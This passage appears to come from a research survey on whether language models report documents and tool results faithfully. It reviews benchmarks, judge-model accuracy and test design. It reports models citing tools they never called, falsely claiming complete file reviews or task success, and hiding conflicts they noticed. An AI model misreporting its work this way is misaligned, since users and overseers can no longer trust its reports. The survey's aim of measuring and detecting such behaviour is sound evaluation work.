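Memory has little to do with most of these tests, because a model cannot have memorised a fictional balance or the result of a program that crashed. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests questions that a model could try to answer from memory. In 750 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property, the tool returns a value, such as a share price, that differs from the one the model has probably memorised. Another 250 questions need no tool.

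If memory interfered strongly, models would often call the tool and then ignore its result. After calling it, 17 of the 19 models ignored the result only about 1% to 7% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B did so 15% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 38%. The more common failure was not calling the tool, which happened in 12% to 29% of the tasks, depending on the model. In both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the larger model ignored results less often than the smaller one, whereas interference from a larger store of facts would produce the opposite pattern.

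These rates are much lower than the failure rates on altered passages in Zhang and colleagues' study, perhaps because a changed share price is less unexpected than a changed historical fact. Soni also did not check what each model remembered, so some of the tool results may not have contradicted it.

Skipping a tool becomes a misreport if the model implies that it used one. Two small models that Soni left out of the main ranking, GLM-4 9B and Mistral 7B, made no valid calls. Several of their answers still cited a tool by name and gave plausible values.

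### What a recall score could still predict

Knowing more facts doesn't help a model report the balance of a fictional account. A closed-book score could still help predict misreports if it reflects how readily a model answers without the information it needs.

Let *d* be the chance that a model recognises an unusable return, and *g* the chance that it gives an answer anyway after recognising it. If it passes on every bad return that it doesn't recognise, then

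$$\text{misreport rate}=(1-d)+d\times g$$

When the tool reports an error, *d* is close to 1, so the misreport rate is close to *g*. That rate was zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the model handles all the failures it detects in the same way, its 18.8% misreport rate on failures the tool doesn't report must come almost entirely from not detecting them. A closed-book test can't measure *d* because it involves no tool results. At best, it measures something like *g*, which matters most when the failure is visible and the user is pressing for an answer.

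Even *g* may not be one stable habit. Llama 3.1 8B took part in four of the tool studies and in Jung and Gonen's test of invented names:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B's error rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Describing things that don't exist (Jung and Gonen) | 7.3% | Lowest of 6 |
| Claiming success after a visible failure (Zhu and colleagues) | 6.0% | Lowest of 6 |
| Inventing a tool when it has none (Yin and colleagues) | 62.5% | Highest of 4 standard models |
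| Stating wrong values after a tool fault (Kaynar and colleagues) | 25.9% | Highest of 4 |
| Ignoring a tool's result (Soni) | 30.4% of all tasks | Highest of 19 |

The first two rows fit the idea of a shared disposition, since a model that readily admits ignorance about an unknown name also admits that a tool has failed. The other three rows don't fit. Part of the explanation is that Llama 3.1 8B calls tools indiscriminately, doing so on 98% of Soni's questions that needed none. Someone who chose this model for its caution on a closed-book test would have correctly expected it to admit visible failures, but would have been badly wrong about how it behaves when a tool is missing.

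A model's rate of misreporting can also change with the prompt or the tool, while its recall score stays the same because the facts stored in its weights haven't changed. A plain instruction lowered Claude Sonnet 5's rate of false success from 34% to 3%, and the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies that were dishonest ranged from 0% to 45% depending on what the tool returned.

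## What should a model do when the document or tool is wrong?

A tool can return a clear, plausible value that is false. Suppose a user asks for the population of a city that has 480,000 people. The model queries a statistics database, where a typing error has turned the figure into 840,000. The model can reply in at least three ways:

| Reply | Faithful to the return? | Correct about the world? |
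|---|---|---|
| "The city has 840,000 people." | Yes | No |
| "The city has 480,000 people." | No | Yes |
| "The database gives 840,000, but I remember about 480,000, so check this." | Yes for the first figure, but the return doesn't support the second | Yes, because both statements are true |

A strict document test such as FACTS Grounding could fail the third reply for using outside knowledge, even though the reader can see where each figure came from.

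Part of the disagreement about recall and faithfulness comes from the choice between these two scores. Suppose two models each receive 100 false figures. One knows 20 of the true values and silently corrects 10 figures, while the other knows 80 and silently corrects 40. If both repeat the rest, their faithfulness scores are 90% and 60%, and their correctness scores are 10% and 40%. Readers will conclude from the faithfulness scores that memory interferes with reading, or from the correctness scores that knowledge makes a model more reliable. Someone who thinks the capabilities are separate can point out that both models corrected half of the errors they could have recognised, so they differ in what they know but treat sources the same way.

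Published studies differ in the same way. Repeating a false passage counts as success in the experiments on models that follow memory instead of a passage, but repeating a false tool result counts as failure in the main study of such results.

### How often models accept false returns

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) report that study in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models three tools and altered the results. The first tool was web search, and another model rewrote its results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. The second was a sub-agent, a model that summarises a document on request, and one main claim in its summary was false. The third ran the model's code for arithmetic problems but multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor.

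The adoption rate is how often the model used the false content in its final answer after receiving it. The override rate is the same measure, counting only items the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
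| Code execution | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A high adoption rate is not necessarily a fault, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because people give models tools to supply information the models lack. The override rate is more worrying, although a model that is unsure of its answer might reasonably change it after reading several search results. Switching is harder to justify when the fact is settled. All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after a corrupted search. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, had override rates of 33% to 40% on a smaller set of search questions.

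In arithmetic tasks, six models adopted a wrong result 40.2% of the time when it came from their own code, but only 1.8% of the time when the user stated the same number in the prompt. In web search tasks, models adopted false content slightly more often when it came as a passage in the prompt than when it came from the search tool. Testing how models treat a false passage therefore doesn't reliably show how they treat a false tool result.

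### Whether knowledge helps a model resist

A model that knows the true population has a reason to doubt 840,000, so a good recall score might predict better behaviour in this case. For web search, it does to some extent. Models with higher closed-book accuracy tended to adopt fewer false answers, with a correlation of −0.72 calculated from the published results for the 14 models.

Some of that link is automatic, because a model that doesn't know an answer has little basis for rejecting the one it finds. The override rate removes most of this effect by counting only questions that the model can answer. Its correlation with closed-book accuracy is −0.60, with a 95% interval from −0.86 to −0.10. Without the two Gemini models, which had high closed-book accuracy and low override rates, the correlation weakens to −0.35. For the other two tools, the correlation between adoption and accuracy without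 the tool is close to zero (about −0.1 for the sub-agent and −0.2 for code).

Models with similar factual recall can also differ widely in how often false search results override their correct answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 69.5% of the search questions correctly from memory, and GPT-5.4 mini answered 67.8%. False search results overrode 21% of Gemini's correct answers and 66% of GPT-5.4 mini's. The thinking version of Qwen3 30B answered 44.1% correctly from memory and the ordinary version answered 42.3%, but their override rates were 38.5% and 75.2%.

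An older study, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), shows the same gap. It tested six models on 1,294 questions about topics such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, first from memory and then with a document whose answer had been altered by varying amounts. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus both answered about 46% to 47% of the questions correctly from memory. When the model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o still gave the document's answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus.

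Wu and colleagues also found that a model adopted the document's answer less often the further it was from the model's own. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It adopted the answer of a document that gave 45 mg but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. They also estimated the model's confidence from the probability it assigned to its answer from memory. Each rise of ten percentage points in that probability lowered the chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

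A closed-book score measures only whether the model answered correctly. These results suggest that the model's confidence also matters, as does how much weight it gives that confidence against a source.

### The case for strict faithfulness

If a model never departs from its source, a reader can check what it reports line by line. The reader can't do that if the model silently corrects errors. If a summary of the museum report gives Racim's true birth year, an editor who reads the summary will never learn that the report contains a misprint, and the misprint may go into the printed catalogue.

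The model's memory may also be wrong, and it is a poor check on private records or recent events. On news questions in the *ClashEval* set, Claude 3 Opus was right 11% of the time from memory and 97% of the time with an accurate article. If the city in the example had just merged with its suburbs, 840,000 would be right, and the model's correction would introduce an error.

Sometimes the user wants the false statement itself. A summary of a novel should keep the novel's geography even where it differs from the real world, and a lawyer summarising a witness's testimony needs to report what the witness said, including the parts that other evidence contradicts.

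### The case for correction

Someone who asks for a city's population usually wants the true figure, not just the one in a particular database. Repeating a source's error can also be dangerous, for example if it concerns a drug dose. Wu and colleagues mention news reports that Google's AI summaries advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved erroneous or satirical pages. That advice would be unacceptable even if it matched the pages exactly.

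But permission to overrule a source has a cost. Wu and colleagues tried a rule that kept whichever answer the model was relatively more confident in, the one from memory or the one based on the document. For GPT-4o, the rule lowered their measure of errors from trusting a wrong document by 19.7 points, and raised the measure of errors from distrusting a right one by 6.4 points. Let *w* be the share of disagreements in which the document is wrong and the model is right, and suppose that in all the others the document is right. The rule then improves accuracy only if

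$$19.7\,w>6.4\,(1-w)$$

which requires *w* to be above about 25%. Their dataset deliberately contained many wrong documents. A hospital whose records are nearly always more reliable than the model's memory would be well below 25%, and the rule would make its answers worse.

Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they told six models to compare search results with their own knowledge. The rate at which the models adopted false answers fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but their accuracy when the results were correct also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling the models to check conflicting results with further searches lowered the adoption rate less, to 70.0%, but didn't reduce accuracy.

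### Reporting the value and the doubt separately

The third reply in the population example mostly meets both demands. It shows readers what the database contains and gives those who want the truth a reason to check. Replying this way also protects readers against the model's own errors. When the document gave a dose of 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, which was closer to the correct dose but still wrong, and which hid the document's error. If it had reported the 300 mg and added that it recalled 20 mg, a doctor would have known to look the dose up.

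Users can ask a model to follow a document strictly or to use its own judgement. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to use reasonable judgement about a document rather than adhere to it strictly, it followed the document less often, and its confidence in its own answer had more effect on whether it did so. If a user has asked for strict adherence, the model should report the source's claim in the main text, but a separate note about a suspected error would rarely do harm.

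Models seldom write such notes. Yang and colleagues found a warning in 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content from search or code. Excluding Meta's Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of its search cases, the figure was 1.5%. Yet two Qwen models with readable reasoning mentioned a conflict there in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted a wrong result from code, and stated the correct value in 73% and 64%. Some of these conflicts concerned rounding or formatting, so the 88% and 96% may overstate how often the models questioned the number itself.

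An instruction to disclose conflicts barely changed the adoption of false values, which fell from 75.4% to 72.0% for search. But the adoption rate is a poor measure of whether the instruction worked, because it includes answers that adopt a false value and warn about it.

Anthropic treats going along with a known falsehood as dishonest. In one of its June 2026 tests, it asked Claude one question about whether something exists and another that assumed it does. Claude passed only if it rejected the false premise both times. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, even though Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview had higher net scores on recall. But when users proposed wrong answers to science and mathematics problems, the two Mythos models reached the right answer more often than any of the Opus models.

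In both tests, the falsehood is in the user's question. Anthropic has a separate test for "uncritically reporting flawed results", which it lists under diligence instead of honesty. That classification makes sense when a model fails to notice the flaw. If the model notices the flaw but doesn't mention it, the problem is closer to the one in the false-premise test.

### Where the two-part reply fails

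Some formats, such as a spreadsheet cell or a database field, have room for only one value and can't hold "840,000, but probably 480,000". In the arithmetic test by Yang and colleagues, the model had to put its result on a final line, which the grading program read. A model could write a warning above that line, but any program that extracted only the number would discard the warning.

The designer of such a format has to decide in advance what the field means. If it records what the database returned, the model should enter 840,000. If it should hold the best estimate of the population, 480,000 may be right, provided someone has accepted the risk of the model overruling good data. If neither figure is safe to use, leaving the field empty or noting the doubt in a second field is better than entering either figure alone.

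Frequent warnings can also become useless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tool returns are false, and a model flags 6 of these and 5% of the correct ones. Only 6 of its about 56 warnings, or 11%, will be justified, and users will soon learn to ignore them. A model with outdated knowledge could easily do worse, since every new office-holder or record would look like an error.

### When the output hides the error

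A model can't flag a problem it has no way to notice. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. A search for documents from 1920 matched 4,772, but the tool fetched at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". The search had worked, but there was a fault in the formatter, the code that turns a tool's internal result into the text the model reads.

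Jeffries gave three models the same tool results in the original wording and in a repaired version that stated the missing information. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These shares of their answers contained a claim that was false or that the evidence could not support:

| What the original output left out | Original wording | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a long text went unsearched | 100% | 8% |
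| The list of matches was incomplete | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which of two numbering systems an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% |

"The search found 20 documents" did not count as an error, while "the archive contains 20 documents" did. Attributing the figure to the search made the statement defensible, but a user could still believe that 20 was the total. The last row shows that a label isn't always enough, since models kept presenting document numbers as numbers for scanned pages. Jeffries concludes that the software has to reject the wrong kind of number.

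Judge models missed the same faults. Jeffries showed three of them a fixed set of false answers about the first three kinds of fault. They accepted the answers in 90 of 90 verdicts when they saw the original output, and rejected them in 90 of 90 when they saw the repaired output. Asking whether the answers were true instead of whether they were supported made no difference by itself. In a further test with 46 false answers written by models, judges that saw only the tool output accepted 96% when asked whether the answer was supported and 98% when asked whether it was correct. With the missing facts added, they still accepted 61% as supported, but none as correct.

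These rates come from cases that Jeffries built around known faults in one system, so they don't show how common such faults are. The repaired wording also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, and these probably account for some of the improvement. Coding agents that searched for similar faults also found them in two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and OpenClaw's maintainers accepted a correction. Better factual recall would not have helped in any of these cases.

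## What a useful test of faithfulness and tool reporting would measure

When a model reads a museum report on Mohammed Racim and gives his correct birth date, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model took the date from the report or remembered it. To find out, a tester has to vary both whether the model can recall each fact and what the supplied material contains about it.

### One fact in eight cells

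The tester begins by asking for the fact without any material. One correct answer may be a lucky guess, so the tester should ask several times in several wordings, as Calderon and colleagues did, and count the fact as known only if the model gives it reliably. The tester then supplies material that supports the fact, contradicts it, omits it or is unusable. For Racim's birth date, this produces eight cells:

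| Material | Faithful report | Typical error if the model knows the date | Typical error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports: the report gives 24 June 1896 | "The report gives 24 June 1896" | Few errors, because memory can supply the date even if the model misreads the page | It gives another painter's birth date |
| Contradicts: the report gives 24 June 1869 | "The report gives 24 June 1869", with or without a note of doubt | It silently writes 1896 | It misreads the date, as it might on an unaltered page |
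| Omits: the report covers only his paintings | "The report gives no birth date" | It adds 24 June 1896 | It invents a plausible date |
| Unusable: a database returns "#Zx!!" as the date | "The database returned an unreadable value" | "The database gives 24 June 1896" | "The database gives 3 May 1901" |

Giving the altered report to a model that never learned the date provides a baseline, because altering a passage can make it harder for any model to read.

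Here are invented results for three models. Each number is how many of 100 replies in that cell were unfaithful.

| Cell | Poor reader | Relies on memory | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports, fact unknown | 22 | 3 | 3 |
| Supports, fact known | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Contradicts, fact unknown | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Contradicts, fact known | 24 | 45 | 6 |
| Omits, fact unknown | 16 | 4 | 30 |
| Omits, fact known | 16 | 40 | 30 |
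| Unusable, fact unknown | 12 | 4 | 30 |
| Unusable, fact known | 14 | 34 | 30 |
| All cells | 17% | 17% | 17% |

All three models have the same overall rate but different problems. The poor reader makes 22 errors on supported facts it can't recall and only 8 on those it can, so a test built from documents about famous subjects would miss most of its misreading. The second model reads well when it can't recall the fact, but it replaces information in the document with what it recalls. The guesser fills gaps equally often whether or not it can recall the answer, so better recall would make more of its additions true but wouldn't make them less frequent.

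The facts a model can recall usually concern better-known subjects, and documents about those subjects may be easier to read. The tester can reduce this problem by using the same document to compare models that can recall a given fact with models that can't. Fictional records, such as the account balances that Sethi and colleagues used, add facts that no model can recall.

Errors in sorting facts into known and unknown also shrink the measured gap between the two groups. Suppose the true rates are 45% for known facts and 5% for unknown ones, but a tenth of the facts in each group belong in the other. The observed rates will be 41% and 9%, which reduces the gap from 40 points to 32.

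When a model consistently gets a fact wrong, a tester can use the error to see how the model handles a genuine document that contradicts it. For example, if a model reliably gives 1894 as Racim's birth year, the tester can show it a museum report with the correct date. This avoids planting falsehoods that a sensible reader might doubt.

### The errors to count

A test should report these errors separately, because they have different causes and a grader needs different evidence to find them:

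| Error | Example | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | The summary adds that a Paris museum owns a Racim painting | The whole document |
| Altered value | 48 paintings become 84 | The original value |
| Omission that changes the meaning | The report calls an attribution disputed, and the summary just names Racim as the painter | A list, made in advance, of points the summary must keep |
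| Overgeneralisation | "Two of the five miniatures had faded" becomes "the miniatures fade" | The scope and tense of the original claim |
| False claim of success | "I checked both databases", when the model queried one | A log of the calls that ran |
| Undisclosed failure | One database timed out, and the reply doesn't mention it | A log of what each call returned |
| Needless abstention | The model says it can't find the date, which is on page two | Items whose material does contain the answer |

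The designer also has to decide how strict to be. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had eleven annotators examine 660 summaries, one by each of ten models for each of 66 passages. The annotators marked each suspect phrase as unwanted, questionable (people might disagree that it is an error) or benign. A benign addition is clearly not in the passage, but common knowledge or logic supports it, so a reader would accept it.

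Counting different labels changed the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of ten when only unwanted errors counted, and seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too. The share of its summaries with at least one counted error rose from 49% to 84%. These rates apply only to summaries that Bao and colleagues selected for being hard to grade. A hospital and a travel magazine could reasonably want different rankings, so a test should publish the counts for each level of severity.

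### Coverage

An empty summary contains no false statements, and a test that counts only errors would give it a perfect score. A faithfulness score therefore needs a second number beside it:

$$\text{support}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{claims in the summary}}\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\text{essential points reported}}{\text{essential points in the document}}$$

Suppose a document has ten essential points. A short summary makes three claims, all supported, and covers three of the points, so its support is 100% and its coverage is 30%. A longer summary makes 20 claims, 19 of them supported, and covers nine of the points, so its support is 95% and its coverage is 90%. A test that fails any summary with an unsupported claim would pass the short summary and fail the longer one, although most readers would prefer the longer one with its one mistake corrected.

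On the image questions in the FACTS suite, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro rank differently depending on whether the test measures coverage or contradictions. Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts for each question. A judge model then checked whether an answer included those facts and whether it contradicted the list, the image or common knowledge. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of answers without contradictions, at 65.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifth at 58.8%. On coverage, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7% and GPT-5 mini scored 58.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the highest share of answers that passed both checks.

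For tool reports, the equivalent risk is that a model reports a failure every time. Zhu and colleagues could not detect this because all their tools failed. The crossed design can detect it because its supporting material includes tools that worked.

### Checking the report against the log

A grader can't tell whether a model's statement "I reviewed all the files" is true from the statement alone, but can check it against the log of the model's tool calls, often without a judge model.

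Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test on this comparison. They gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as auditing the security of a billing program, and asked each model to report the scope of its review. The files fitted into every model's context window, and all the tools worked. A program counted a file as read if the log showed that the model had received at least one line of text found only in that file.

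Even by this lenient rule, the models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A judge model, which received the final report and the list of unread files, then sorted the incomplete runs:

| What the report said about the unread files | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 19.6% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Claimed a complete review | 52.8% |

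The misleading share (the last two rows combined) ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. It was about 55% over all runs, including complete ones. Requiring models to delegate work to other agents made them read more files, but didn't make their reports on incomplete reviews more honest.

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files, which is a good way to test for omissions that matter. They recorded in advance which lines a reader needs to see to find each defect. Models reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all those lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. When models falsely claimed a complete review, their reports missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for reports from runs that had opened every file. Reports in which models disclosed a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers were told that the review was incomplete.

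These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly against a Claude Opus model, which could bias the comparison. The method is more valuable than the percentages because it doesn't require guessing what the model intended and works even when the finished review is good.

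A log can be wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined 34 tools, taken from four agent benchmarks, that are supposed to change data. In a clinical benchmark, the tool returns a message that it has saved each record, but by design it never saves anything, and the grading program counts the message as proof. A model that reports "I updated the record" is faithful to that message, even though no record has changed. A test therefore has to store the calls that ran and the data that came back, which show whether the model reported honestly. It also has to store the actual state of the files or database afterwards, to check whether the report was true.

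Judge models can't replace the check on the final state. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents on tasks such as changing a booking, and used the final database to check whether they had succeeded. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in 45% to 47% of the failures. Advani tested whether five judge models could identify these false claims from the transcripts, using AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false claim of success as more suspect than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, because the judges took confident closing messages as a sign of success. A simple program trained on the wording of earlier transcripts reached 0.83 on new tasks, but its training labels came partly from the database, so it can only supplement a check on the final state.

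### How accurate the graders are

There is no log to check a summary against, so a test of summaries usually depends on a judge model or a trained detector. Bao and colleagues tested 12 of these graders on their 660 summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 57.65%, and Vectara's HHEM-2.1 scored 55.68%.

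Bao and colleagues deliberately chose passages on which popular detectors disagreed about most of the summaries, so these graders would do better on a typical set. The graders also date from 2024. The result still matters for comparing today's leading models, because their remaining errors may be mostly subtle. Human annotators found the task hard too. When they worked alone, their agreement in some batches was no better than chance, and it rose only after they discussed the cases.

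The judges for the current version of FACTS Grounding are newer, but their validation figures are not reassuring. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. From the published precision and recall, it is possible to work out the counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses it caught | Grounded responses it wrongly failed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 75.9% |
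| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 71.6% |

A judge that marked every response as grounded would have an accuracy of 78.8%, higher than either of the judges used, but would catch no errors. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose the judges by the average of their F-scores for grounded and ungrounded responses, which gives both classes equal weight. Both judges score about 65% on this measure.

Errors of this size compress the differences between models. If *s* is the true share of grounded responses, *h* the share of those that a judge passes and *f* the share of ungrounded ones that it passes, then

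$$\text{observed pass rate}=hs+f(1-s)$$

Averaged over the two judges, *h* is about 0.78 and *f* about 0.42, so two models that truly differ by 20 points would appear only about 7 points apart. With these values, no model could score below 42%, yet o3 and o4-mini scored 36% and 29%. Either many of their responses failed the separate check on whether they addressed the request, or the judges are harsher on some models than on others. Uneven judging would be worse than shrinking the gaps between models, because it could reverse their ranking. A validation set should therefore contain enough responses from every model to estimate *h* and *f* for each.

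A capable judge can also apply the wrong standard. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) studies closed-book answers that judges compare with a short reference. If the reference is "24 June 1896" and a model answers "24 June 1896, in Algiers", the answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the reference, which doesn't mention the place.

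Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then gave seven judge models faithfulness prompts and correctness prompts. On the 300 answers written by Mistral 7B, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of the 147 that people had accepted when given the faithfulness prompt, but only 40 when given the correctness prompt. Claude Opus 4.7's count hardly changed, from 28 to 24, apparently because it already judged truth when given the faithfulness prompt. A more elaborate correctness prompt did not consistently improve the results further, so the improvement came from naming the right standard.

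The judges may be good at grading summaries, because detail that is absent from the source is an error in a summary, but Valjakka and colleagues had no human labels for faithfulness. The mistake could still distort a comparison of recall with reading. If an overly strict judge marks down extra detail on both tests, models that give longer answers will lose points on both, and the two scores will correlate because of style. In the crossed design, each reply needs one label for faithfulness and another for correctness.

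The kind of label affects reliability as well. Researchers usually measure agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. Kaynar and colleagues had two Claude models grade the same 216 runs in two ways. When the judges sorted runs into kinds of behaviour, such as drifting from the goal or fabricating an answer, they agreed on 67% and kappa was 0.58. When they compared the final answer with the known correct one and chose between correct, fabricated and honest failure, they agreed on 94% and kappa was 0.91. A test should therefore base its main score on answers that a grader can check, and use behavioural labels only to explore why a model failed.

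High agreement between graders doesn't guarantee accuracy. Jeffries' three judges unanimously accepted false answers. Graders also need the relevant evidence. Sethi and colleagues gave their judge the tool's description as well as the tool return so that it could spot false excuses for declining. Its labels agreed well with a person's (kappa 0.89), but the sample was only 30 replies.

A program can check some answers without a language model judging them. Kaynar and colleagues wrote one that looked for an answer's main values in the tool outputs and recalculated simple totals. An earlier version, which asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated, had rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. With the program's checks and no language model judging the final answer, the share of runs in which agents fabricated fell from 17.3% to 13.4%. It didn't fall when a tool returned only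 part of the data, because the answers still matched the rows the agent received. To catch that error, a tester has to compare the answer with the complete table, which is possible when the tester removed the rows.

### A study across many models

To find out whether recall scores predict faithfulness, researchers would have to run both kinds of test on the same model versions with the same settings. Reasoning should be on in both tests or off in both, because it changes recall scores so much. Researchers would also need a general capability score from tests that include neither recall nor document work. If the correlation disappears after they control for that score, a recall test gives a buyer no information about faithfulness beyond what the general score provides.

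Each task needs repeated runs because models don't behave the same way each time. If a model misreports half the time, a rate based on 20 runs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and one based on 100 runs has a standard error of about 5. But repeating a task doesn't make up for having few tasks. Smyth and colleagues, who used five scenarios, acknowledge this limitation.

The number of models matters most. To calculate it, statisticians convert a correlation *r* to a scale on which its sampling error is nearly constant, using the function artanh. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists, the required number is

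$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2+3$$

For *r* = 0.3, artanh(*r*) is 0.31, so *n* is about 85. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.2 would take about 194. Controlling for general capability adds one more model. With the 15 models in the FACTS table, the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 is about 19%.

The formula assumes that the models are independent, but models from one developer resemble one another. If each developer contributes *m* models, and differences between developers account for shares ρₓ and ρᵧ of the variance in the two scores, the required number rises by a factor of roughly

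$$1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y$$

In the FACTS data, those shares were about one quarter and one half. With five models per developer, the factor is 1.5, so the study would need about 128 models from about 26 developers. That many open and commercial models exist, but most are much weaker than the leading ones. The researchers would have to report the correlation among leading models separately, and that sample would again be small.

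Researchers should also correlate recall with the score in each cell of the crossed design. If memory interferes with reading, models with better recall should do worse where the material contradicts or omits a fact they can recall, and no worse on facts they can't. Because models differ in how many facts they can recall, researchers should give the cells the same weights for every model. Otherwise, the mix of facts would change with the recall score.

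### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment on a single model could show whether teaching it more facts changes how it reads documents, which a comparison of even 128 models could not. Researchers would start with facts the model doesn't know, choose half of them at random, and train the model on those without documents. They would then give it altered documents about all the facts. Because the taught facts were chosen at random, fame or difficulty couldn't explain a difference between the halves. If the model overrides the document on 25% of the taught facts and 5% of the others, the new memories caused the extra errors.

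The same experiment can test whether knowing more facts improves the model's reading in general. The researchers would also give the model documents on unrelated subjects before and after training. Because any extra training can alter a model, they need a second copy trained for equally long on text that contains none of the facts. They should also repeat the training several times from different random starting points.

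This kind of experiment needs many documents instead of many models. If a change in training alters the grade on a share *d* of the documents, and the net improvement is δ, the number required for 80% power is about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{\delta^2}$$

If 5% of summaries become faithful and 3% become unfaithful, *d* is 8%, δ is 2%, and the researchers need about 1,570 documents.

The same method can test other changes, such as switching reasoning on or tuning with documents. Training a model to abstain should reduce errors where the material omits the answer or is unusable. A rise in abstentions on documents that contain the answer would show that the training also made the model decline needlessly.
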